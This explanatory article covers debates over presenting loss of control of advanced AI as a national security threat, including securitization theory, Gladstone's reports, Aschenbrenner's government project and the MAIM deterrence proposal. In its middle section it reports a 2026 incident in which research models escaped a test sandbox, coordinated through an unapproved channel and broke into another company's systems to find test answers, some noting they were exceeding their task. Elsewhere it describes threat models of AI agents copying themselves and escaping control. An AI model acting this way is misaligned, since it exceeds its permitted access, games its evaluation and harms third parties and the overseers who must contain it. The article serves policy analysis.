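# Presenting loss of control of advanced AI as a national security threat

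## What it means to treat loss of control of AI as a national security threat

Loss of control of artificial intelligence means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Some people who fear this present it as a national security threat to the defense establishment: the armed forces, the defense ministry, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons agencies, with their contractors and advisers. They hope to gain allies with money, legal authority and technical expertise. Others who share the fear prefer to describe it as a danger to all of humanity, and some want to avoid the language of security altogether. Most of the debate has taken place in the United States, with Britain and China playing smaller parts.

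The strategy is difficult for defense officials because their institutions exist to deal with adversaries. Armies plan against enemy armies, and intelligence services watch people who intend harm. But a well-meaning American company could lose control of an AI system without any adversary being involved.

### Loss of control and the dangers next to it

People disagree about how severe a scenario must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only severe scenarios, in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider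 even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

Lawmakers have defined loss of control more broadly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise*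 (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and on a loose enough reading it would include a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, worried that such looseness would lead people to raise false alarms. They proposed a scale with three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The scale is useful here because only the upper two degrees seem like matters for a defense ministry.

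Stix and colleagues also found that the American military already uses the phrase "loss of control" for other things. In defense documents it can mean that an adversary has seized an autonomous or nuclear weapon, that someone has stolen or compromised information, that pilots have had a mishap in air combat, or that something has interfered with command and control. So an officer who hears a warning about loss of control of AI may well picture an enemy taking control of the system, which is nearly the opposite of what the speaker means.

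Three other dangers often come up in the same briefing. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as a criminal planning a cyberattack with it. Theft occurs when a spy or hacker copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. And a rival country might build better AI first. All three involve a human opponent, and governments have established responses to them: policing and cyber defense against misuse, counterintelligence against theft, and export controls and more spending against a rival's lead. These responses do little to stop an AI system that causes harm through its own conduct. Some make that problem worse, since governments usually respond to a rival's lead by building faster.

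Loss of control can overlap with misuse. Somebody could instruct an AI system to escape human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognizes that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes "adversarial" loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human control and adapts to countermeasures, from "accidental" loss of control, in which, for example, many automated systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. He thinks adversarial cases need a planned series of escalating responses, up to shutting down power grids, and that governments would have to authorize such plans at the level of national security. For accidental cases, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which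 governments could install now with fairly little political difficulty. If he is right, a good part of the problem can be handled without the military.

### Securitization theory

Scholars of international relations call what these advocates are doing "securitization", which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. The best-known account, *Security* (1998) by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, describes it as a series of steps.

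First, a speaker claims that something must survive, that a danger threatens its existence, and that there is little time left. The speaker is usually someone with enough standing to get a hearing, such as a minister, a general or a famous scientist. The theory calls the thing under threat the referent object. Traditionally this is the state, but it can be a culture, an economy or the human species. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of normal rules.

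Securitization requires the audience to accept the claim, and a speaker who fails to persuade has made only a "securitizing move". The three scholars treated a successful claim as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, like betting, "giving a promise, naming a ship" (a line E-International Relations quotes from the book). A society can therefore securitize a danger that hardly exists and ignore a real one. If the Pentagon came to treat loss of control as a mortal threat, that would be evidence of good advocacy, but it wouldn't help answer the technical question of how likely loss of control is.

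In the case of AI, the speaker might be a senator or the founder of an AI laboratory, and the audience might be defense officials. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, might be the United States, and the threat might be an AI system that nobody can stop. The exceptional measures might include classified testing or the power to order a company to switch off its model. Scholars call it macrosecuritization when the referent object is humanity instead of a single country.

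Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde saw security as a sign that normal politics had failed. They generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining and debate, because once an issue is labeled a security threat, officials can invoke survival to cut off discussion, hide what they are doing and push opponents aside. The people with the authority to declare a threat are also often those who gain power from the declaration. Still, they accepted that a state facing an implacable aggressor may have no choice, and that security language is tactically attractive to people who want attention for a neglected problem, such as environmental damage. Someone worried about AI in a government that is busy with other things is in much the same position.

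A middle way is to describe AI as a risk rather than a threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 statements about AI by American government bodies, scientific organizations and news media. Some followed a logic of threat, with a named adversary, urgency and a case for exceptional measures. Others followed a logic of risk, describing conditions that might lead to harm, often with no enemy, and asking for precautions and safety margins. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly of the risk kind. Twenty-five texts are a small sample, and what people said may differ from what they did. Still, the distinction shows why loss of control is an awkward subject for defense institutions, since it is easiest to describe as a risk and they are most used to dealing with threats.

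Whoever takes up the issue will also reshape it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words appear near one another in official AI policies from 2023 to 2025. In American texts, "safety" appeared near robustness and reliability, while in Chinese texts *anquan*, which means both safety and security, appeared near stability. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments using the same vocabulary are regulating different things. Word counts cannot fully prove this, but the warning also applies within a single government, where a spy agency and a standards office may both agree to work on "AI safety" and mean different jobs by it.

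### What the defense establishment can supply

The most obvious attraction of treating loss of control as a national security threat is money. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is by far the largest recipient of the funds Congress votes on each year, and it pays for research through bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. A program that would be enormous for an AI safety charity is small for the department. The armed services and intelligence committees in Congress also matter because their members shape the budgets and write the laws.

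Testing facilities are more scattered. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, oversees the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience studying dangerous things in secure facilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the department evaluate how likely loss of control is. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, has extensive expertise in breaking into computers and defending them. Presidential directives, starting with the National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024 (NSM-25), have involved several of these agencies in testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

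The government's capacity to test AI systems is easy to overrate. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired Air Force general write that respondents agreed the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity for such testing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, but this finding reflects poorly on the institutions that advocates hope to enlist. Advocates who want the Pentagon to test AI systems may find that it has to build the capacity first.

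Intelligence is hard to get outside government. A company can study its own models, but only a government with spies and satellites has much chance of learning that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model and is hiding it. Some of this work can use public material. *Signals in the Noise* is about detecting loss of control using open sources and security firms' reports on cyberattacks.

Most of the legal authority lies outside the defense establishment. In the United States, the Department of Commerce handles export controls, and the Department of Homeland Security handles the protection of civilian networks. A national security argument can still lead agencies to use these powers quickly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new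 models from the AI company Anthropic, at a time when Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI. Britain has a similar division. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the civilian science department, while the Ministry of Defence and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ have much of the security expertise.

### One incident described three ways

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the tests in an environment designed to keep the models off the internet. They reached the internet anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised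 an alarm on July 19, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gave a fuller account. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never planned to release. Many copies of it were working at once and exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. Some noted in their written reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task but went ahead anyway, while a few declined to take part. The models obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It expected attackers' deliberate use of similar abilities to be an additional problem in the future.

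Here an AI system acted outside human direction for days, with no misuse, stolen model or foreign rival involved. The case was fairly mild because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI shut the research model away. Regaining control was neither impossible nor ruinously expensive, so the event looks like a deviation on the Apollo Research scale. Within weeks, people in Washington were describing it in very different terms.

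One description is that a company failed to make its technology safe. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of other groups signed, stressed that OpenAI had designed the test, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards. OpenAI's own account supports this description. The monitors it used elsewhere were not running on these tests, and it estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had already noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. On this view, the public and other businesses harmed by such failures need protection, and the remedy is familiar regulation: an investigation by Congress, binding standards and independent oversight. A bill from six House members would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according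 to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). But the law would have to cover work inside the laboratory, because rules that apply only when a company sells a product would not have covered this model.

The same facts can also make a national security case. In an August 10 letter, Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues asked about OpenAI's possible negligence and warned of "serious implications for America's national security" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Describing an incident as a security threat brings in other agencies. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release, and he cited the incident as proof that such testing was needed.

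The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. Nonpublic information that it gave the department would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Securitization theory predicts this kind of speed and secrecy, although the bill keeps a right of appeal to the courts. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI's disclosure, and it applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were being tested, and the government could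 answer that the test stopped being structured once the models were inside another company's systems.

The harder problem with describing loss of control as a national security threat is that there may be no enemy. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company, and a Chinese open-source model had helped with the defense. Discussion tends to turn to a rival country anyway. According to CyberScoop, five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration had been too passive about OpenAI and too heavy-handed with Anthropic, and warned that such erratic handling could push users toward Chinese alternatives. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns a rival's gain and has little to do with why the models left their test environment.

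Finally, one can describe the incident as an early sign of a danger to everyone alive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September, he tied the incident to the "existential risk" of new AI products and cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills all human beings within a decade above 10%. His subcommittee on disaster management can demand documents but can do little to prevent extinction, and no existing agency has that job. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a remedy that fits the premise, writing "Pause AI development" and "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," as Common Dreams reported. A pause in one country would leave laboratories elsewhere at work, so this remedy eventually requires an agreement between governments.

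The incident only partly supports this last description. It showed that models could defeat the controls around them and would do so for something as trivial as a test score, which is evidence of both ability and tendency. But the models were seeking test answers, which OpenAI described as "a rather narrow testing goal". An argument from this incident to extinction needs further assumptions about what goals more capable systems will pursue and whether anyone will be able to stop them. OpenAI did respond with a small pause of its own. It temporarily halted one kind of training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The decision did not bind any other company.

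## The case for winning over the defense establishment

A laboratory that pauses to study a worrying result, as OpenAI did, may lose its lead to one that doesn't. People who want to bring in the defense establishment often start from this problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He thought the problem of controlling such systems was solvable but easy to get wrong if AI began improving very quickly. In the chapter about government, *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but that its laboratories would have to coordinate to do so. He doubted that commercial rivals would manage this without the state.

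Theft makes the problem worse because whoever receives a stolen model decides how carefully to run it, regardless of the original developer's precautions. Aschenbrenner thought that probably no private company could stop a Chinese intelligence service that made stealing the weights its top priority. Protection at that level would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure government rooms and physical defense of the data centers. Only a government can provide some of these protections.

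Defense bodies also routinely plan for events they may not think likely, which suits a danger whose probability is disputed. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the US State Department commissioned, applies this approach to AI. It recommends that the government write contingency plans for AI emergencies and draw up "indications and warnings", the signs that intelligence analysts watch for before a crisis. It also calls for several overlapping safeguards with a wide margin for error, because the worst outcomes would be severe and irreversible. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for change on this scale, since they led the United States to build a whole new system of deterrence, arms control and civil defense.

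Another reason is money. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power once it saw AI as a matter of survival. He pointed to the spring of 2020, when, within weeks, politicians who had been dismissing Covid-19 shut down the country and approved spending worth more than a tenth of national output. But most of that money for AI would go toward building it, and only some toward controlling it.

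Finally, a security argument may get further in Congress than an argument for regulation. The commentator Jason Ross Arnold observed in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countering China's efforts to dominate AI is a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Restrictions on American companies don't have the same bipartisan support. But the parties agree about beating a rival, and advocates would still have to persuade them to worry about an American model that nobody can stop.

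### Gladstone AI and the State Department

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had run an AI start-up, began briefing US officials on AI risks in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials at their early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year, the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, was then chief executive of their four-person company, Gladstone AI.

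In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, delivered the 247-page report in February 2024 and published it on March 11. The team had spoken to more than 200 people, including staff of the leading laboratories. It also spoke to experts on weapons of mass destruction, according to Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

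Harris and colleagues named two catastrophic risks, weaponization and loss of control. By loss of control they meant that a future system might become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They argued that competition between laboratories made both risks worse, and proposed that the government act in stages. Over the first one to three years it would set interim safety rules, tighten export controls on AI chips and create an observatory to track the technology. Meanwhile it would train officials, write contingency plans and pay for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Congress would then create a regulator to license AI development, establish civil and criminal liability, and provide emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Finally, a treaty and an international agency would extend the rules abroad.

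The "breakout timeline" is one example of security planning applied to AI. It is the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. Regulators would choose a target, such as 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions, and set rules to keep the timeline at least that long. Contingency planners would say how much warning they needed. The most drastic measure would have made it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

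Despite its military vocabulary, the report mostly proposed civilian measures, including a licensing agency, liability law and a treaty. The security argument got these proposals a hearing but did not guarantee agreement. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold without some outside shock. The report's first page said that its views were not the government's, and the State Department did not respond when TIME asked whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI. The commission therefore shows little more than that one office was interested.

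Gladstone's next report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), focused instead on how the United States could run a government-backed program to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris spent a year on the question, interviewing more than 100 specialists, touring data centers with former special forces operators and visiting dozens of congressional offices to find out what politicians would consider. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Much of their evidence came from unnamed insiders, and they redacted parts of the text, so outsiders cannot fully check the evidence.

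This report presents loss of control as a problem of military usefulness. Harris and Harris wanted the project to develop AI that could disable an adversary's capabilities, and pointed out that such a tool is no good if it behaves unpredictably or carries out its instructions with disastrous side effects. This is a shrewd argument to put to an officer, who can accept it without believing anything about human extinction. The drawback is that they also wanted the project to weigh its control techniques against "an imperative for speed", because they thought the race had already begun. They said construction of a secure data center might have to start within months. A year earlier their firm had proposed a legal ceiling on training. Their proposals had changed a great deal since then, perhaps to suit their audience or perhaps because events had changed their minds. They still acknowledged that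 superintelligence might prove uncontrollable and that this should be a huge factor in national strategy.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

The second Gladstone report drew on Aschenbrenner, whose essays had appeared in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him a few months earlier, allegedly for leaking information. He had also written an internal memo criticizing the company's security.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to keep improving in startling jumps and a model to do something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own. Officials might also discover how much China had stolen. He did not think the government would necessarily nationalize the labs. It might work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, while the labs merged "more-or-less" voluntarily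 and a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site.

He gave two reasons for preferring this to private development under regulation. The first was that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a company's chief executive should no more command it than command nuclear missiles. The constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, he argued, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

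Aschenbrenner's other reason was speed. Safety standards and years of careful evaluation might work if AI developed slowly. But suppose that AI systems are doing the research themselves and the situation changes every week. Tests of whether the next model will obey are ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help to resolve them. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. Aschenbrenner thought that deciding whether to delay in these conditions was more like fighting a war than regulating an industry. He was confident that a government project would decide better than start-ups, but not that it would decide well.

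He presented this mainly as a forecast, but it also supports early lobbying. If the government will step in regardless, persuading officials now affects only when they do it and how well they prepare, and he thought a couple of years' notice would be very valuable. The argument won't convince anyone who thinks a government project is avoidable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) accepted that governments would become more involved but still rejected the project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. For the project to succeed, they wrote, the United States would have to stay ahead, avoid war with the countries it was leaving behind, keep the technology from terrorists, prevent a power grab at home and avoid building a system it couldn't control. They rated the risk of loss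 of control as high, the same rating they gave to letting companies carry on with little oversight.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the best-known attempt to fit loss of control into military thinking, and it also rejects Aschenbrenner's project. Its three writers had unusually good credentials for their audience. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a national commission on AI and security, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

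People could lose control of advanced AI gradually, as companies and armies hand it more and more decisions because those who refuse fall behind. Each step might look sensible, but eventually nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving the country defenseless. People could also lose control if one person deliberately released a capable AI agent without safeguards and told it to survive and spread. Such an agent might copy itself between data centers and steal money online, as North Korea's hackers do.

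The route to loss of control that matters most to Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy is the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Suppose an AI researcher was as good as the best people and 100 times as fast, and a developer ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. People could not follow what was happening, and they could not test the later stages in advance without risking the disaster they were testing for. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if anyone started such a process at full speed with existing safeguards, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default".

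States might start one anyway. During the Cold War some people said "Better dead than Red", and the authors fear that officials facing a similar choice would accept a chance of losing control above 10 percent. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought the first atomic test was acceptable only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

Defense planners are used to threats from an adversary, and a rival state's superintelligence project is one. Americans are in danger if China loses control of a superintelligence, but also if China keeps control, because it may use the superintelligence to dominate them. China faces the same two dangers from an American project. Each government therefore has a reason to stop the other's project without settling which outcome is more likely, and an official who thinks loss of control is science fiction can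 support the same policy as one who fears it. The argument applies less well to a state's own laboratories, because deterrence is aimed at other states.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three simpler policies. Leaving AI companies alone would put dangerous models in the hands of terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. An American "Manhattan Project" would be visible from space and easy to attack, and China would not wait for it to succeed. The paper instead proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, and matches each to one of the routes to loss of control.

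Deterrence deals with the recursion, while nonproliferation covers the lone person who releases an agent and terrorists who want AI's help to make a virus. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track each chip, as they do with enriched uranium, and chips could report their location and disable themselves if smuggled. Companies would protect their weights against criminals and disloyal employees. Governments would test models before release, partly because they keep much of the relevant knowledge about weapons secret.

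The paper's competitiveness measures include making chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, building drones, admitting more foreign scientists and adopting AI in the armed forces. Two others are relevant to gradual loss of control. AI agents would have legal duties of care and loyalty to the people they serve, and leaders would use AI forecasts to make better decisions. These seem weak remedies for a process that the paper describes as almost irresistible under competition, especially when the same chapter calls for bringing AI into military command, though with human approval for any severe or escalatory attack.

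### How MAIM is meant to work

The authors call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side dared attack because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded. It begins with spying. An intelligence agency looks for signs that a rival is attempting a recursion or some other bid for dominance, and the authors think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get inside most AI companies. If the agency finds something alarming, its government can climb a ladder:

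1. It continues to spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. It attacks data centers or their power plants openly through computer networks, or deletes code.
4. It attacks those sites physically.
5. It strikes many data centers at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

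*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that cyberattacks would usually be enough to stop a rival's AI project and that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Ideally, nobody would need to attack at all, because a government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to risk starting one. Every state would then hold back, and superintelligence would come later. The paper says that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this deterrence already exists by default, but that governments should make it safer. They should tell one another how they would respond at each stage of escalation, build data centers far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They should also agree not to harden their data centers against attack, an idea modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile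 defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the other advocates about how secure American AI should be. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers want the government to make it secure enough to keep out Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists but not a superpower. They think that trying to keep out China would take years, drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and make China more likely to attack.

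*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the standoff will not last for decades. Governments tired of the threat of sabotage would gradually accept inspections and perhaps joint off-switches. Meanwhile, AI would make everyone richer, and relations might improve. States could then agree, in something like a treaty, to allow a slow recursion under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and shared benefits.

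### Objections to MAIM

MAIM depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing, and Arnold doubted that they can in an August 2025 article in AI Frontiers. Chips and data centers are visible, but progress can also come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior US policymakers said it surprised them. Work is also spread across many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough might leave only days to respond. An agency that can see enough to monitor a rival can probably also steal the rival's work, which speeds up the race that monitoring is supposed to restrain.

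Overestimating or underestimating China's progress could be disastrous. If American analysts took chips bought for a national cloud service as evidence of a superintelligence project, Washington might attack for no reason. If they missed a new design, China might win outright. Since each side would know the other was guessing, each might strike early.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered that most of these dangers come from any race to superintelligence and that MAIM reduces them by adding communication and inspections. They cited projections in which a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If it were faster, states could agree to intervene earlier. The first part of this answer is fair, but it concedes that poor visibility could start a war and relies on rivals cooperating to fix the problem. The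 2026 incident at OpenAI also gives reason for doubt, because the company took days to discover what its own models were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would often know less. MAIM targets large research projects, which are easier to spot than one test gone wrong, but people can lose control of AI in smaller events too.

Other critics question whether the red line is clear enough. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAD relies on everyone being able to recognize a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the original proposal falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat of consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the recursion is a red line, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors would clearly justify disruption. They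 added that vague lines can also deter. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no one has tried to find out. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI laboratories already automate more and more of their research, and it is far from obvious when "AI-assisted" work becomes "fully autonomous".

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organization RAND argued that a state loses its project whether it abandons it out of fear or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that threats still help by making the state spend heavily on protection and by steering it toward less risky methods. If it pressed on regardless, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Rehman and his colleagues also called sabotage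 "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja considered it self-defense against a state whose attempt to gain total dominance was itself coercive. A government that sincerely believed it was building superintelligence to protect itself would disagree.

MAIM assumes that superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts this. He thinks that even a far more advanced country could not be sure of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because it could never rehearse the attack and the enemy could use decoys or move its weapons. A nuclear power could therefore survive even if a rival built superintelligence. Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such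 an attack could still cause a war. If Fearon is right, the threat of dominance is a weaker reason for sabotage, and the case for it depends more on the risk of losing control of AI. Officials would then have to take that risk seriously in its own right, which MAIM had seemed to make unnecessary.

Barnett and Scher were more sympathetic to the idea because they want AI development to slow down. They worried that it needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. They rated its risk of loss of control as medium, lower than that of a national project, and its risk of war as high.

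### Who has lobbied, and for what

These ideas reached officials through campaign groups and think tanks as well as reports. On the day Gladstone published its first report, Beall, who had left the firm, launched a political fundraising committee called Americans for AI Safety. It hoped to raise millions of dollars, make AI safety an issue in the 2024 elections and pass legislation by the end of that year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organization, urged policymakers to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into practice. Hendrycks also argued for MAIM in an interview with Lawfare, which covers national security law and policy.

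Some outreach aims to get officials' attention before asking them to adopt a policy. The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, part of a project launched in October 2025, asked policymakers and military planners, among other things, how probable they thought loss of control was. The retired general who co-wrote its foreword lent it a kind of authority that an AI researcher lacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* says the institute was also holding working group discussions on reducing the risk. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, presents alignment as a national security problem. It opens with what frontier models could do for American intelligence and military planning, and China's efforts to use its own.

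Donors have also helped build expertise. RAND's program on the geopolitics of advanced AI, which co-commissioned the papers by Fearon and Mueller, receives gifts from donors including the investor Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both longtime funders of AI safety work. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The papers give some support to that claim, since Fearon's undercuts an argument that many people worried about AI rely on.

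Even MIRI, which favors a worldwide halt, directs its appeal partly to the US national security community. Barnett and Scher asked it to help build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decide to. They argued that officials who doubt the danger of loss of control should still want an Off Switch, because the ability to monitor AI development and enforce limits on it would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

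Harris and Harris, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Barnett and Scher all believe that people could lose control of AI and that the defense establishment should act on it, but they disagree about what it should do. Harris and Harris want the government to start building a fortified data center. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to leave data centers exposed to avoid alarming China, and Barnett and Scher want it to prepare to shut down the most advanced ones. A defense official who accepts that the threat is real and that the defense establishment should act would still have to choose among these proposals.

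## The case for presenting AI as a threat to all humanity instead

Advocates who warn the Pentagon about losing control of AI are asking one country's officials to protect that country. Some people who agree that the danger is an emergency think this is a mistake, because an AI system that nobody could stop would endanger Chinese and American people alike. Officials who hear that the United States is in danger will probably look for a foreign enemy to beat. They could treat a rival government as a possible partner if they believed that all of humanity was in danger. Governments might still take drastic measures, such as a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but they would take them together.

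### Macrosecuritization

Early work on securitization theory rarely covered threats to the whole species. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained that the theory had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily come to see one another as threats, while speakers who say that something larger is in danger struggle to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritization" and used it more broadly than is usual in the debate about AI. They applied it to the Cold War, for example, when each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life.

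A macrosecuritization can shape and limit smaller conflicts, as the contest between the superpowers often did with regional rivalries during the Cold War. Some advocates hope that a shared fear of AI could restrain the rivalry between the United States and China in the same way. But the Cold War united people against other people, so it is weak evidence that fear of AI would have the same effect.

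Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why governments so rarely unite against threats to everyone. His doctoral thesis abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing security narratives. In "humanity securitization", the species is in danger and states must restrain themselves to save it. In "national securitization", the nation is in danger and must become stronger than its rivals. Because no world body has the authority to act for humanity, the great powers decide between these narratives. When they choose the national one, each power fears the others more than the common danger.

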